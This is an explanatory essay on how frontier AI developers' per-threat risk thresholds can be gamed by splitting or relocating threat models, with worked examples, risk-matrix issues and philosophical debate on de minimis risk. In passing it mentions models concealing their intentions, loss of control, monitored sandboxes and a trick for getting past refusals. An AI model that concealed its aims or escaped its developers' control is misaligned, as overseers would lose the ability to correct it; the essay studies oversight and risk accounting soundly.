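# Splitting threat models so that each stays under its risk threshold

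## What is a per-threat risk threshold, and what does it mean to split a threat model?

A per-threat risk threshold is a limit that an AI developer applies separately to each danger on its list. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) typically sort the serious harms their models could cause into a handful of areas, such as help with biological weapons or with cyberattacks, and decide for each area whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. This is an ordinary way to organise an assessment, but limits on each area cap the total risk only if something also limits how many areas there are and what each one covers. A developer that draws the boundaries itself can split a risk that would exceed the threshold into several smaller ones that each pass, even though the model, its users and the harm it could do are unchanged.

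### Threat models, thresholds and safety cases

A threat model describes a route by which an AI system could lead to serious harm, including who or what causes it. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree uses a chatbot to get through steps of making a known pathogen that they could not have managed alone, and then releases it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses nearly the same sense in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), where a threat model is a plausible pathway from a frontier system to catastrophic harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that threat modelling in cybersecurity, the older sense, means finding the threats to a system, whereas in frontier AI it sometimes means finding the threats that the system poses to others. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung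 (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer "risk model" for the second sense because the security term may narrow attention to security risks, though they concede that "threat model" is more common.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity may not proceed as it stands. Koessler and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also sketch a possible threshold for AI, under which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. This second limit is a per-threat threshold because it covers cybercrime but doesn't limit how much the same system may add to the risk of a biological attack.

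A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer commits to further safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even where defences are strong and without a human directing each step. Reaching that level triggers stronger safeguards, but the description of the level includes no figure for how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how willing they are to attack, and how well society has prepared.

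Developers usually start with threat models and derive capability thresholds from them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how its researchers look for plausible ways misuse could cause harm, then work out which abilities would significantly raise the risk of severe harm. They set thresholds at those abilities and design tests that show when a model is getting close. The way a developer divides its threats therefore also affects which abilities it tests for.

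A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked sketch, offered as an illustration and not as a sound case. Its objective is that the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm, supported by evidence that it crosses none of a set of capability "red lines".

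In that sketch, the objective covers the whole system, but the argument addresses one ability at a time. The argument therefore needs a step showing that if no red line is crossed, the overall risk is less than one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues say that showing compliance with the company's own framework is not enough, and that the developer must also explain why staying below those particular thresholds keeps the risk acceptable. Any problem caused by how the developer has divided its threats will arise at this step.

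### Why developers assess threats one at a time

There are good reasons to treat threats separately, and they are easiest to see by comparing biological misuse, cyberattack and loss of control (a system acting on its own in ways its developer cannot stop or correct).

The evidence differs between threats. For biological misuse, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes questions that developers write with biologists, and trials that test how much a model helps novices. Cyber risk is easier to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues report nine cyber risk models in which researchers broke representative attacks into steps, estimated how much AI assistance changes each step, and combined the results. Loss of control has almost no relevant history to estimate from. Each kind of evidence needs its own experts. A virologist, for example, has little to contribute to a dispute about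 whether a model is concealing its intentions.

Safeguards differ as well. A developer can counter misuse by filtering requests and answers, restricting access and watching for suspicious accounts. Those measures do less against a model that misbehaves of its own accord. For that threat, OpenAI describes training its frontier models in sandboxes (sealed computing environments) cut off from the internet, with monitors that check the models' reasoning and actions. Safeguards of this kind are also less mature. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria and found that for loss of control the companies typically offered research directions instead of safeguards.

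Koessler and colleagues add that separate limits let a developer or regulator set numbers where the data allow it, without waiting for the harder cases. Different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because economic damage, deaths, lost trust and violated rights have no obvious common scale. Koessler and colleagues suggest, however, that expected deaths or dollars could serve as a scale for both cyber risk and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

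All of this supports analyzing threats separately, but it gives much less support to accepting risks separately, where each team's verdict stands and nobody assesses the overall risk. Traditional risk management includes a stage where the assessor combines individual risks before judging the system. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers' frameworks tend to have them decide whether to accept each risk individually, and that the combining stage is "often absent or left implicit".

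### Total risk, and who draws the lines

Total risk is the combined risk from all threat models, including those nobody listed. A partition is a way of dividing that total into separate threat models. A model released in a given way has one total risk, which can be partitioned in many ways.

Published policies divide risks into areas in very different ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies as of December 2025, lists two areas for Meta (cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks) and five for Google DeepMind. xAI also has two, but both are very broad: "malicious use" and "loss of control". Anthropic treats all CBRN weapons as one area, while OpenAI's equivalent covers only biological and chemical weapons. Some of these differences reflect which risks each company thinks are worth tracking, and others reflect only where it happened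 to draw the boundaries between areas.

"Partition" is also not quite accurate for these lists. The parts of a mathematical partition do not overlap and leave nothing out, but lists of AI threats have both overlaps and gaps. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a bad actor could use a highly autonomous model to aid a cyberattack, which puts one event under two of their headings. A list can cover the total risk only if it has a residual category for risks that fit no listed threat model.

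All else equal, the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because those scenarios make up a smaller share of the overall risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, which once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. The industry later moved to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allowed about the same total risk.

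AI developers usually write both the list of threats and the risk estimates. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to maintaining a threat model for each area it tracks and to setting thresholds from it, and the company's own Safety Advisory Group approves those threat models. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the uncertainty of the estimates leaves room to do so. A company that controls the list can also split one threat into several, and an outside reviewer could confirm every figure in the risk report without noticing that last year's single entry had become four. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies may game definitions to lighten their obligations under regulatory schemes that sort AI systems into classes. Companies probably have at least as much room to game a list of threats they wrote themselves.

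### Splitting, relocation and two other faults

Splitting means dividing one threat model into several and comparing each with the original, undivided limit. Suppose a developer has set a limit for biological misuse as a whole. An analyst replaces that entry with three, for attacks by novices, by trained biologists and by states, and compares each with the old limit. If all three are just under the limit, their total is nearly three times the limit, yet the report lists each one as a pass. Dividing the entry may be sensible, but giving each part the whole limit is a mistake. Regulators in other fields commonly call this salami-slicing, and have seen it done with construction projects and industrial hazards.

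Relocation means moving a risk into a category with a looser limit, or with none. The same developer might move AI-written phishing emails from "cyberattack", which has a strict threshold, to "fraud", which it handles through its terms of use. The number of entries need not change. Developers do move categories in practice. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced in April 2025 that the company would handle persuasion risks outside that framework, through its specification of model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI did this to escape a limit, and such a move counts as relocation only if the risk is in fact treated more leniently afterwards.

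Two more familiar faults can also make a report falsely reassuring. Underestimation means rating a listed risk too low, for example because testers failed to elicit what the model can do. Better evidence about that risk corrects the underestimate. Omission means leaving a threat off the list, which a wider search for threats corrects. However, most companies in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

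Neither remedy addresses splitting or relocation, because both can occur even when every estimate is accurate and every threat is listed. Someone has to add up the entries to catch a split, and catching a relocation means holding the risk to the limit that applied before it moved. The four faults do overlap somewhat. Moving a risk into a category with no limit has nearly the same effect as omitting it, although the developer has at least written it down. Dividing threats finely also makes underestimation more likely, because when an attack spans two teams' entries, each team may assume the other is counting it.

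A developer could split a threat model on purpose. It could also do so out of habit, by adding a category for each new kind of test and applying the existing limit to each one. Or its biology and cyber teams may work separately and each honestly report a risk below the limit, with no one responsible for adding the two together. These innocent explanations are plausible because frameworks often leave out the step of combining risks. The reasoning is wrong in every case, because each part being below the limit does not imply that the whole is. Intent matters for how much to blame the developer and how far to trust it afterwards, but it doesn't change how much risk the public bears. A reviewer who finds a split list would need separate evidence to allege bad faith.

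### Numerical limits as a simplified model

Few AI developers compare a probability with a numerical limit. Nine of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* use capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate, and all scored below 25%. Some thresholds relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. There are good reasons to avoid numbers. Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds, but advise that for now these should inform decisions rather than determine them, because the estimates are so unreliable.

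Assuming that every threat has a known probability and its own numerical limit is therefore a simplification, but it makes the arithmetic of splitting easy to see. The same logic applies to capability thresholds, where it is harder to see. A developer could divide one dangerous ability into several narrower ones and find that its model falls below the threshold for each, even though a person using those abilities together could do the harm that the original threshold was meant to prevent.

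Capability results also cannot be added together. "Below the threshold in biology" and "below the threshold in cybersecurity" are not quantities, so they have no total. Koessler and colleagues note that when developers set thresholds without reference to risk, the thresholds may inadvertently correspond to different levels of risk for different abilities. A developer whose model stays below every threshold still does not know how much risk it has accepted overall.

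## How can every piece pass while the total fails?

Suppose a developer applies the same limit to each threat model on its list, a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The list has three entries, and the developer's estimates are accurate. Biological misuse, at 0.24%, fails. Cyberattack, at 0.08%, and loss of control, at 0.09%, pass. An analyst then splits the biological entry into three narrower ones, according to who carries out the attack, and compares each with the same 0.1% limit.

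| Threat model | Original list | Divided list |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.24% (fails) | |
| Biological misuse by novices | | 0.06% (passes) |
| Biological misuse by trained biologists | | 0.09% (passes) |
| Biological misuse by states | | 0.09% (passes) |
| Cyberattack | 0.08% (passes) | 0.08% (passes) |
| Loss of control | 0.09% (passes) | 0.09% (passes) |
| Sum of the rows | 0.41% | 0.41% |

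All five rows of the divided list pass, so the developer can truthfully report that no threat on it exceeds the limit. The sum is 0.41% in both columns, because only the headings changed.

Adding the rows gives the exact chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two can happen in the same year. If the five are independent, meaning that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance is 1 − (0.9994 × 0.9991 × 0.9991 × 0.9992 × 0.9991), or 0.409%. Adding is still reasonable, because at probabilities this small the difference is much smaller than the error in any real estimate.

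The developer's original list implied a limit on total risk, though the developer never set one explicitly. Three entries of at most 0.1% each can't total more than 0.3%, so 0.41% is over the limit. With five entries, the implied limit rises to 0.5%, and the same 0.41% is within it. The developer will now accept a larger total risk, perhaps without anyone at the company having decided to.

### How many pieces it takes

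If a total risk R is split into k pieces, the average piece is R/k, and at least one piece must be at least that large. Every piece can therefore pass a limit t only if R/k is no greater than t, so k must be at least R/t. If the analyst can choose the sizes, R/t pieces, rounded up, are enough. For biological misuse, R/t is 0.24%/0.1%, or 2.4, so at least three pieces are needed. In general, k passing pieces can add up to as much as k times t. With a limit of 0.1%, that is 1% for ten pieces and 5% for fifty.

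In practice the analyst can't freely choose the size of each row. If trained biologists accounted for 0.20 percentage points of the 0.24% total, splitting the threat model by attacker would leave their row above the threshold, however finely the analyst split the others. The analyst would have to split that row another way, such as by pathogen.

A threat model can usually be split on another basis. Ziosi and colleagues give a simplified cyber risk model in which moderately resourced criminal groups attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, using AI to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose the phishing messages. The attacker, target and method can each vary separately, so three kinds of attacker, four kinds of target and two methods make 24 rows. If the 0.24% for biological misuse were spread evenly over 24 rows, each would have 0.01%, a tenth of the limit.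 With the same even spread, the total could rise to 2.4% before any row exceeded the limit.

The result applies to limits on quantities that shrink when divided, as likelihood does. Some thresholds don't limit such a quantity. Meta's framework, in a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, places a model at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". Dividing a scenario doesn't keep a model below this level, because a model that enables a biological attack also enables at least one of the narrower attacks. But Meta still decides which scenarios are on the list, so relocation remains possible.

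### Relocation needs no extra rows

Suppose the developer returns to its three-entry list and reclassifies biological attacks by private individuals as user misconduct, which it handles through its terms of use without a numerical limit. This moves 0.15 percentage points out of biological misuse (0.06 for novices and 0.09 for trained biologists). The entry now covers only states, and its remaining 0.09% passes in a single row. The list keeps the same three headings, and its rows add up to 0.26%, below the 0.3% that the original list implied.

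Relocation is therefore harder to notice than splitting. The developer has to move only the excess, R minus t, which here is 0.14 points. A reviewer who counts the rows will find the usual number, and one who adds up their estimates will get a reassuring total unless they include the categories that have no limits. Those categories may have no estimates, since a developer has little reason to calculate a figure it won't compare with anything.

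A looser limit can serve the same purpose. If user misconduct had a limit of 0.5% and its risk were already 0.2%, adding the 0.15 points would bring it to 0.35%, which would still pass.

### Rating scales and worst-case summaries

Many assessors don't have exact probabilities and use a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by its band of likelihood and its band of severity. Each likelihood band often covers a tenfold range, so a risk of 3 in 10,000 would fall in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If that risk is split into four equal parts, each has a likelihood of 7.5 in 100,000 and falls one band lower. If the severity stays the same, the matrix now shows four lower-rated risks instead of one serious one.

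The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* uses the term "accident splitting" for defining one safety issue as two or more accidents, so that each appears to carry less risk. According to the same guidance, there is no single correct level at which to identify issues for a matrix, so analysts choose different levels. Two honest teams could therefore rate the same system differently without either having altered a finished list.

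Like capability results, ratings in words are hard to add together. Bao, Wan and colleagues (2021) found that people used risk matrices to assess single risks, that few researchers had studied how to combine the results, and that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had not offered a solution.

Splitting a threat model can also lower the reported risk when a summary gives only the worst entry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes the highest risk level assigned anywhere in the assessment as a high-level indicator. In the running example, splitting the highest row lowers the maximum from 0.24% to 0.09%. The method also reports an aggregated level for each group of risks, which could expose a split if the pieces stay in the same group and the aggregation adds them together.

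### When small pieces disappear altogether

Splitting does more damage if the developer also discards small risks. Suppose it omits any threat below 0.01% a year as negligible. If an analyst divides biological misuse into 25 equal risks of 0.0096%, the developer omits all of them. Had the report listed them, a reviewer could have recovered the total by adding them up. Instead, biological misuse contributes nothing to the reported sum.

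Chemical regulators face the same problem even when nobody has deliberately split up a risk. The National Academies observed that it would hardly be comforting to learn that no single chemical in drinking water poses a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year if there are hundreds of such chemicals. Three hundred chemicals at that level would together pose a risk of about 3 in 100,000 a year. The Academies describe an alternative, which is to define "negligible" for a group of chemicals as a whole and so limit the total risk to any one person.

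The de minimis principle holds that a decision maker may ignore a risk if it is small enough. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that what counts as small enough must depend on how many people bear the risk, and that this leads to a dilemma. Suppose 1,000 communities, each with 100 people, are considering a chemical that gives every person a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. Each community faces about a 1% chance that anyone in it dies, and might decide to ignore that risk. Across all 100,000 people, the expected number of deaths is ten, and at least one death is nearly certain. Applying the principle locally therefore means ignoring a near-certain death. Applying it to everyone avoids this, but then a regulator would have to consider the whole population over time, including the effects of other chemicals not yet introduced, which is more than any real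 regulator can work out.

Their argument is about which risks to ignore, and they set aside the question of which to accept. A patient may accept a large risk of side effects for a cure without ignoring it. So the argument counts against discarding small threats before totalling them, but it doesn't show that per-threat limits are wrong. Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice", and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) continued the dispute in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The practical defence is more convincing when someone other than the assessor has fixed the list of risks. A cut-off can then save effort on trivial entries, but it gives much less protection if the assessor can make entries trivial by dividing them.

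### Ways to divide a risk

The table divides threats **by actor**, which is natural because a state and a lone novice need different kinds of help. But the boundaries between actors are imprecise, and moving one can matter as much as adding a row. If trained biologists came out at 0.11%, an analyst could reclassify final-year students as novices and bring both rows under the limit.

An assessor can split a threat model by target. An attack tool that works against hospitals may also work against banks and water utilities, and the assessor can assess each one separately. Threat models can also be split by geography. A developer that assessed biological misuse country by country could pass in every country even if the worldwide risk exceeded the threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators consider people within one mile of a plant for one limit and within 50 miles for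 another. They suggest that AI limits may need no geographic boundary, since companies offer their services worldwide.

An assessor might split a threat model by method, listing each pathogen or each way of breaking into a computer network separately. The chances of success for separate methods add, but those for the successive steps of an attack multiply, because the attacker has to complete every step. To discourage artificially low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies could ask separate assessors how much a model helps with the ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release of a biological weapon. If a model made success 30% more likely at each of these five steps, the whole attack would be about 3.7 times as likely to succeed (1.3⁵). The suggestion is sound as long as someone multiplies the answers, because a reviewer who judged each 30% increase to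 be modest would badly underestimate the total increase.

When risk is split **by model version**, the pieces are in different reports, often months apart. Developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to a baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider this sensible in general, partly because a difference is easier to measure than an absolute level. But the baseline can be the company's own previous model. If the hypothetical developer allows each release to add up to 0.1 points, three releases could add 0.06, 0.09 and 0.09 points of biological risk and pass each time. The total increase would be 0.24 points, and no report would contain that figure.

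The same thing can happen across a whole industry. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. With the second baseline, each new model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends lighter measures for open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) that are well below the closed-source frontier, although it says that a comparison at release doesn't show how much harm could follow. As the frontier advances, a model of a given ability would come to qualify for lighter measures without being any less dangerous.

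Risk builds up when a rule allows a small increase each time and measures the next one from the new level. Resetting the baseline alone doesn't cause this. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. That baseline also moves, but the rule allows no increase, so applying it repeatedly doesn't raise the permitted level.

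A developer can split a risk **by time period**. A risk of 0.24% a year is about 0.06% a quarter. If the annual limit falls between those figures, a developer that reassesses its models every three months and compares each quarter's risk with the annual limit will pass every time, even though the risk for the year exceeds the limit. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year, so comparing their limits requires converting them to a common unit.

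Splitting threats by size of incident can hide the total harm. A limit on events that kill 1,000 or more people, like the objective in the safety-case sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, doesn't cover ten attacks that kill 150 people each. Rating scales can also understate frequent small incidents. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) includes an example from Cox and colleagues in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the one-ounce spill would count as a negligible hazard and score only "medium" overall. The first machine spills more than 52 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

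### Scenarios that fall between two pieces

In the running example, every part of the risk ended up in some row, even if the row was too lenient. But a scenario that combines two pieces can be left out completely. For example, someone could use a model to break into a DNA supplier's computers and disable the screening that would have blocked an order for a dangerous pathogen. The biology team assumed that suppliers' screening works, and the cyber team counted only attacks that steal money or shut down services. Neither team counted this attack, though each handled its own entry competently. If such attacks carried a risk of 0.05% a year, the five rows would still add up to 0.41%, but the true total would be about 0.46%.

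Adding the rows can't reveal the gap, and the total can also be too high because two teams might count the same attack. From the sum alone, a reviewer can't tell which mistake the teams have made. Raman and colleagues recommend evaluating how a model's capabilities interact and how models interact with each other, so someone at least looks at the borders between the pieces. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors trace how one risk could spread or grow into another and write additional scenarios for what they find.

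Splitting a threat model more finely creates more pairs of entries to check. Three entries make three pairs, five make ten, and 24 make 276. Most of those pairs will never produce a plausible attack, but someone has to look at them to find out.

Splitting an assessment by model or by date also leaves gaps. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm together than either could alone, so assessing each separately may reveal no problem. Splitting by date can miss harm that develops slowly. Koessler and colleagues suggest a twelve-month period for AI risk limits because it fits the business year, but they acknowledge that this would exclude a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. An AI developer could pass every annual assessment while someone was building such a weapon.

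### Why a narrower scope needs a stricter limit

The analyst gave each new row the full 0.1%, ignoring Koessler and colleagues' principle that, all else equal, a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter time period. The separate rocket-launch limits were stricter because each covered fewer scenarios. If the 0.1% is divided equally, each biological row gets about 0.033%, and all three fail. With an unequal division, at least one row must still fail, because the three rows add up to 0.24%, which is more than the 0.1% they have to share.

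Applied consistently, the principle removes any advantage from splitting, but it doesn't stop a developer from moving a risk into a category that has no limit. The words "all else equal" also leave room for argument, because Koessler and colleagues allow looser limits where the benefits are greater or where reducing the risk would cost more. A developer could claim on either ground that a narrow row deserves the whole 0.1%, but an outsider can dispute an explicit argument about benefits or costs more easily than a change of headings.

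The same paper also suggests that companies could set thresholds at the same level for different risks, such as cyber and CBRN, to spend their safety budgets consistently. This is in some tension with the scope principle unless the categories are about equally broad. If "cyber" covers two scenarios and "CBRN" covers twenty, equal limits allow much more risk per scenario in cyber than in CBRN.

Dividing a risk limit among many rows is hard in practice because risk estimates are imprecise. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A developer that divided its 0.1% limit over 24 rows would have to tell a risk of 0.004% from one of 0.01%, and it is doubtful that anyone can do this for biological misuse. This is a reason to prefer a few broad rows, but it doesn't justify applying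 the full limit to each narrow one.

Later work on frontier AI addresses aggregate risk directly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce aggregate risk across successive models by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list the criteria for accepting aggregate risk as an open problem. They note that risks interact, that some are much easier to measure than others, and that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Developers can set a proportionally lower limit for each narrow entry when they split a broader one, but they have no agreed way yet to decide whether the broader limit was right.

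## When is it legitimate to divide a risk?

Analysts have to divide a risk to estimate it. Nobody can estimate the probability of "biological misuse" directly, but a virologist may be able to say how hard a particular pathogen is to grow, and an intelligence analyst may know how many groups have tried. Dividing a risk for this purpose is legitimate as long as someone combines the estimates before deciding whether to accept the whole risk. How to combine them depends on whether the parts are steps in one attack or different ways of carrying it out.

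### Steps multiply and routes add

In the running example, biological misuse had a risk of 0.24% a year. An analyst might have reached that figure by following one chain of events. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some group makes a serious attempt with the model's help, a 40% chance that such a group gets the materials, a 20% chance that a group with the materials produces a working weapon, and a 6% chance that the weapon causes a catastrophe. All four have to happen, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities to get 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.0024, or 0.24%.

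A step with a probability above the 0.1% limit doesn't show that the whole chain is above it. All four steps here are far above the limit, and they would all still be above it if the last step were 0.6% instead of 6%, but the whole chain would then come to 0.024% and pass easily. A low figure for one step is more informative, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. If one step has less than a 0.1% chance of success, the whole chain is below the limit, though this covers only attacks that need that step.

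Routes are alternatives, so their probabilities add. Suppose the 40% chance of getting the materials consists of a 25% chance of buying them and a 15% chance of stealing them, and no group does both. The buying route then has a risk of 0.15% and the theft route 0.09%, for a total of 0.24%. The theft route is below 0.1%, but that doesn't justify accepting it separately, because releasing the model creates both risks at once. Multiplying the two risks would be a far worse mistake, because the result, about 1 in 740,000, is roughly the chance of two separate catastrophes in the same year, one by each route.

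### Separate assessors for separate steps

Division can also make gaming harder, which is why Koessler and colleagues suggest separate assessors for the stages of a biological attack. Someone who estimates the whole risk can see whether their answer will block a release. This is harder to see for someone who estimates only one stage, such as whether a group with the right materials could make a weapon, and their answer also has less influence on the decision. If one of the four assessors in the example halved their figure, the total would fall to 0.12%, which is still above the threshold.

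The protection is much weaker if all the assessors err in the same direction. If each of the four gave a figure one fifth too low, the combined estimate would fall to 41% of its true value (0.8⁴), or 0.098%, and pass, though none of the four figures would look unreasonable. This could happen without collusion, because people who work for the same company may share its optimism. Koessler and colleagues also suggest using more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company, which should make a shared bias less likely.

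Whoever draws up the chain can also influence the result. An analyst could add four more steps, such as recruiting a technician or avoiding police attention, and give each an 80% chance of success. That would also bring the total down to 0.098%. The extra steps are justified if the assessors made their original estimates on the assumption that all these things would go well. If they had already allowed for possible failures at these steps, the analyst has counted the same obstacles twice.

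Separation can also make the estimates less accurate. A group that has obtained the materials is probably more competent than most, so its chance of producing a weapon might be 35% instead of 20%, which would raise the total to 0.42%. An assessor who knows nothing about the other steps may give the figure for an average group. It would be better to tell each assessor what to assume about the earlier steps without revealing the other assessors' estimates.

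Even a perfect version of this procedure wouldn't prevent splitting. A company could appoint honest assessors for each step of 24 narrow attacks, multiply their answers correctly, and still compare each result with the full limit.

### What counts as one risk?

Philosophers have run into the same difficulty, called the problem of individuation, with the de minimis principle. If a decision maker may ignore any risk below a certain size, there has to be a correct way to count risks. Otherwise, which risks they may ignore depends on how someone happened to describe them.

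Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a homeowner who wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 similar houses has asbestos in the walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two types are equally harmful. The chance of releasing each type is therefore 1 in 20,000. If the homeowner ignores any risk below 1 in 15,000, he can ignore each type separately and start drilling. But if he treats asbestos as a single risk, the chance is 1 in 10,000 and he has to take it into account.

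Standard expected utility theory doesn't have this problem, because it weights each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results. The homeowner gets the same answer whether he lists one kind of asbestos or two. The problem comes from applying a cut-off to each item before adding. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the practice of excluding unlikely possibilities "inescapably partition-sensitive".

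Smith finds that always using the most detailed description to fix the partition makes things worse. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete, in amounts that could differ in millions of ways. Described in enough detail, every possible result of drilling, including the harmless ones, has a probability below the cut-off, so the homeowner has nothing left to base a decision on. The interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives a starker example, in which someone divides the risk of a pandemic that ends civilisation into single hours, such as 13:00 to 14:00 on 4 January 2055. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 26 million for each hour, far below the cut-off of 1 in 10,000 that the Comte de Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century.

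Choosing a better cut-off doesn't help much either. Martin Peterson, whose account Lundgren and Stefánsson take as their starting point, proposed a vague limit instead of an exact number, and thought that nobody would doubt that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson ask whether this would still seem right in a world of 10²⁰ people, where it would mean 100 million expected deaths. They agree with Joseph Fiksel that a risk can be negligible only in the context of a particular activity and the people who bear it. But someone has to choose that context, which means choosing a partition. Matthew Adler had suggested that the principle might at least save effort. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that it saves effort only if people apply it locally, and that applying it locally can lead them to ignore a near-certain death.

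Smith's own solution is to base the cut-off on abnormality instead of probability. He would let people ignore an outcome if it is abnormal enough, meaning that it would need a special explanation if it happened. A bus ride that takes far longer than usual needs an explanation, such as a breakdown, but losing a hand of poker doesn't. Abnormality doesn't add up the way probability does. Finding asbestos of either colour is as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two, so dividing the risk by colour makes no difference.

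Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, object that it would be foolish to ignore diseases that are abnormal but cheap to treat. They add that extreme levels of radon (a radioactive gas) in a building are more abnormal and more dangerous than moderate levels, so Smith's rule could excuse people from considering the worst cases. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A disease is less abnormal once the patient has symptoms, and knowing that radon levels are low on average doesn't mean that a high level would need a special explanation. He accepts that his rule sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and thinks this is right. For example, someone choosing between two grocery shops needn't consider the tiny chance of hitting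 a diplomat's car on one of the routes and indirectly causing a nuclear war.

Smith's reply is fairly convincing as a defence of ignoring far-fetched possibilities in everyday life. But his measure would be a poor basis for limiting total risk, for the same reason that it solves the asbestos problem. A hundred separate threats together are only as abnormal as the least abnormal one, even if the chance that at least one occurs is nearly a hundred times the chance of any single one. A developer could keep adding threats to its list without raising the measure.

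This debate is about ignoring risks, but the counting problem applies equally to accepting them, because in both cases someone compares a single risk with a fixed threshold.

### Grouping by decision, cause or harm

A natural proposal is to count everything that follows from one decision as one risk. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't release it only for use by certain attackers or against certain targets. Releasing the model means accepting all the resulting risks, so it makes sense to judge them together. This proposal works well against splitting by attacker, target or method.

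Grouping risks by decision doesn't stop a developer from splitting the decision itself, for example by releasing a model in three stages or treating each update as a new decision. Environmental regulators faced much the same problem and had to develop legal tests for whether two construction projects are really one. Grouping by decision also fails when several decision makers each contribute a little. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores tiny chances and wants to avoid the small burden of trying, nobody acts and the asteroid almost certainly hits. Several AI developers could make a similar mistake if each dismisses its own small addition to a shared risk.

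Grouping by **cause** is useful for choosing safeguards. If the same trick for getting past a model's refusals works for novices and for trained biologists, one fix may reduce both risks, and one failure may increase both. But an attack can have many causes, such as the model, the trick, a careless supplier and the attacker's motive, and each would group it with a different set of attacks. Koessler and colleagues discuss the legal "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model. Grouping by this test would put all the relevant harms together, but it would also include a vast number of cases to which the model contributed only marginally. They suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, but acknowledge that the boundary between direct and indirect effects is blurry.

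Grouping by **harm** handles the asbestos case, because the two types are equally bad and so count as one outcome. It would also combine attacks by novices and by states if they killed the same number of people. In one version, discussed in the interview, two outcomes are the same if they are equally good or bad. But outcomes are almost never exactly equal. An attack that kills 1,000 people isn't quite as bad as one that kills 1,001, and even a delay of one second could make a small difference, according to the interview. An assessor could use broad bands of harm instead, but would then have to decide where each band ends.

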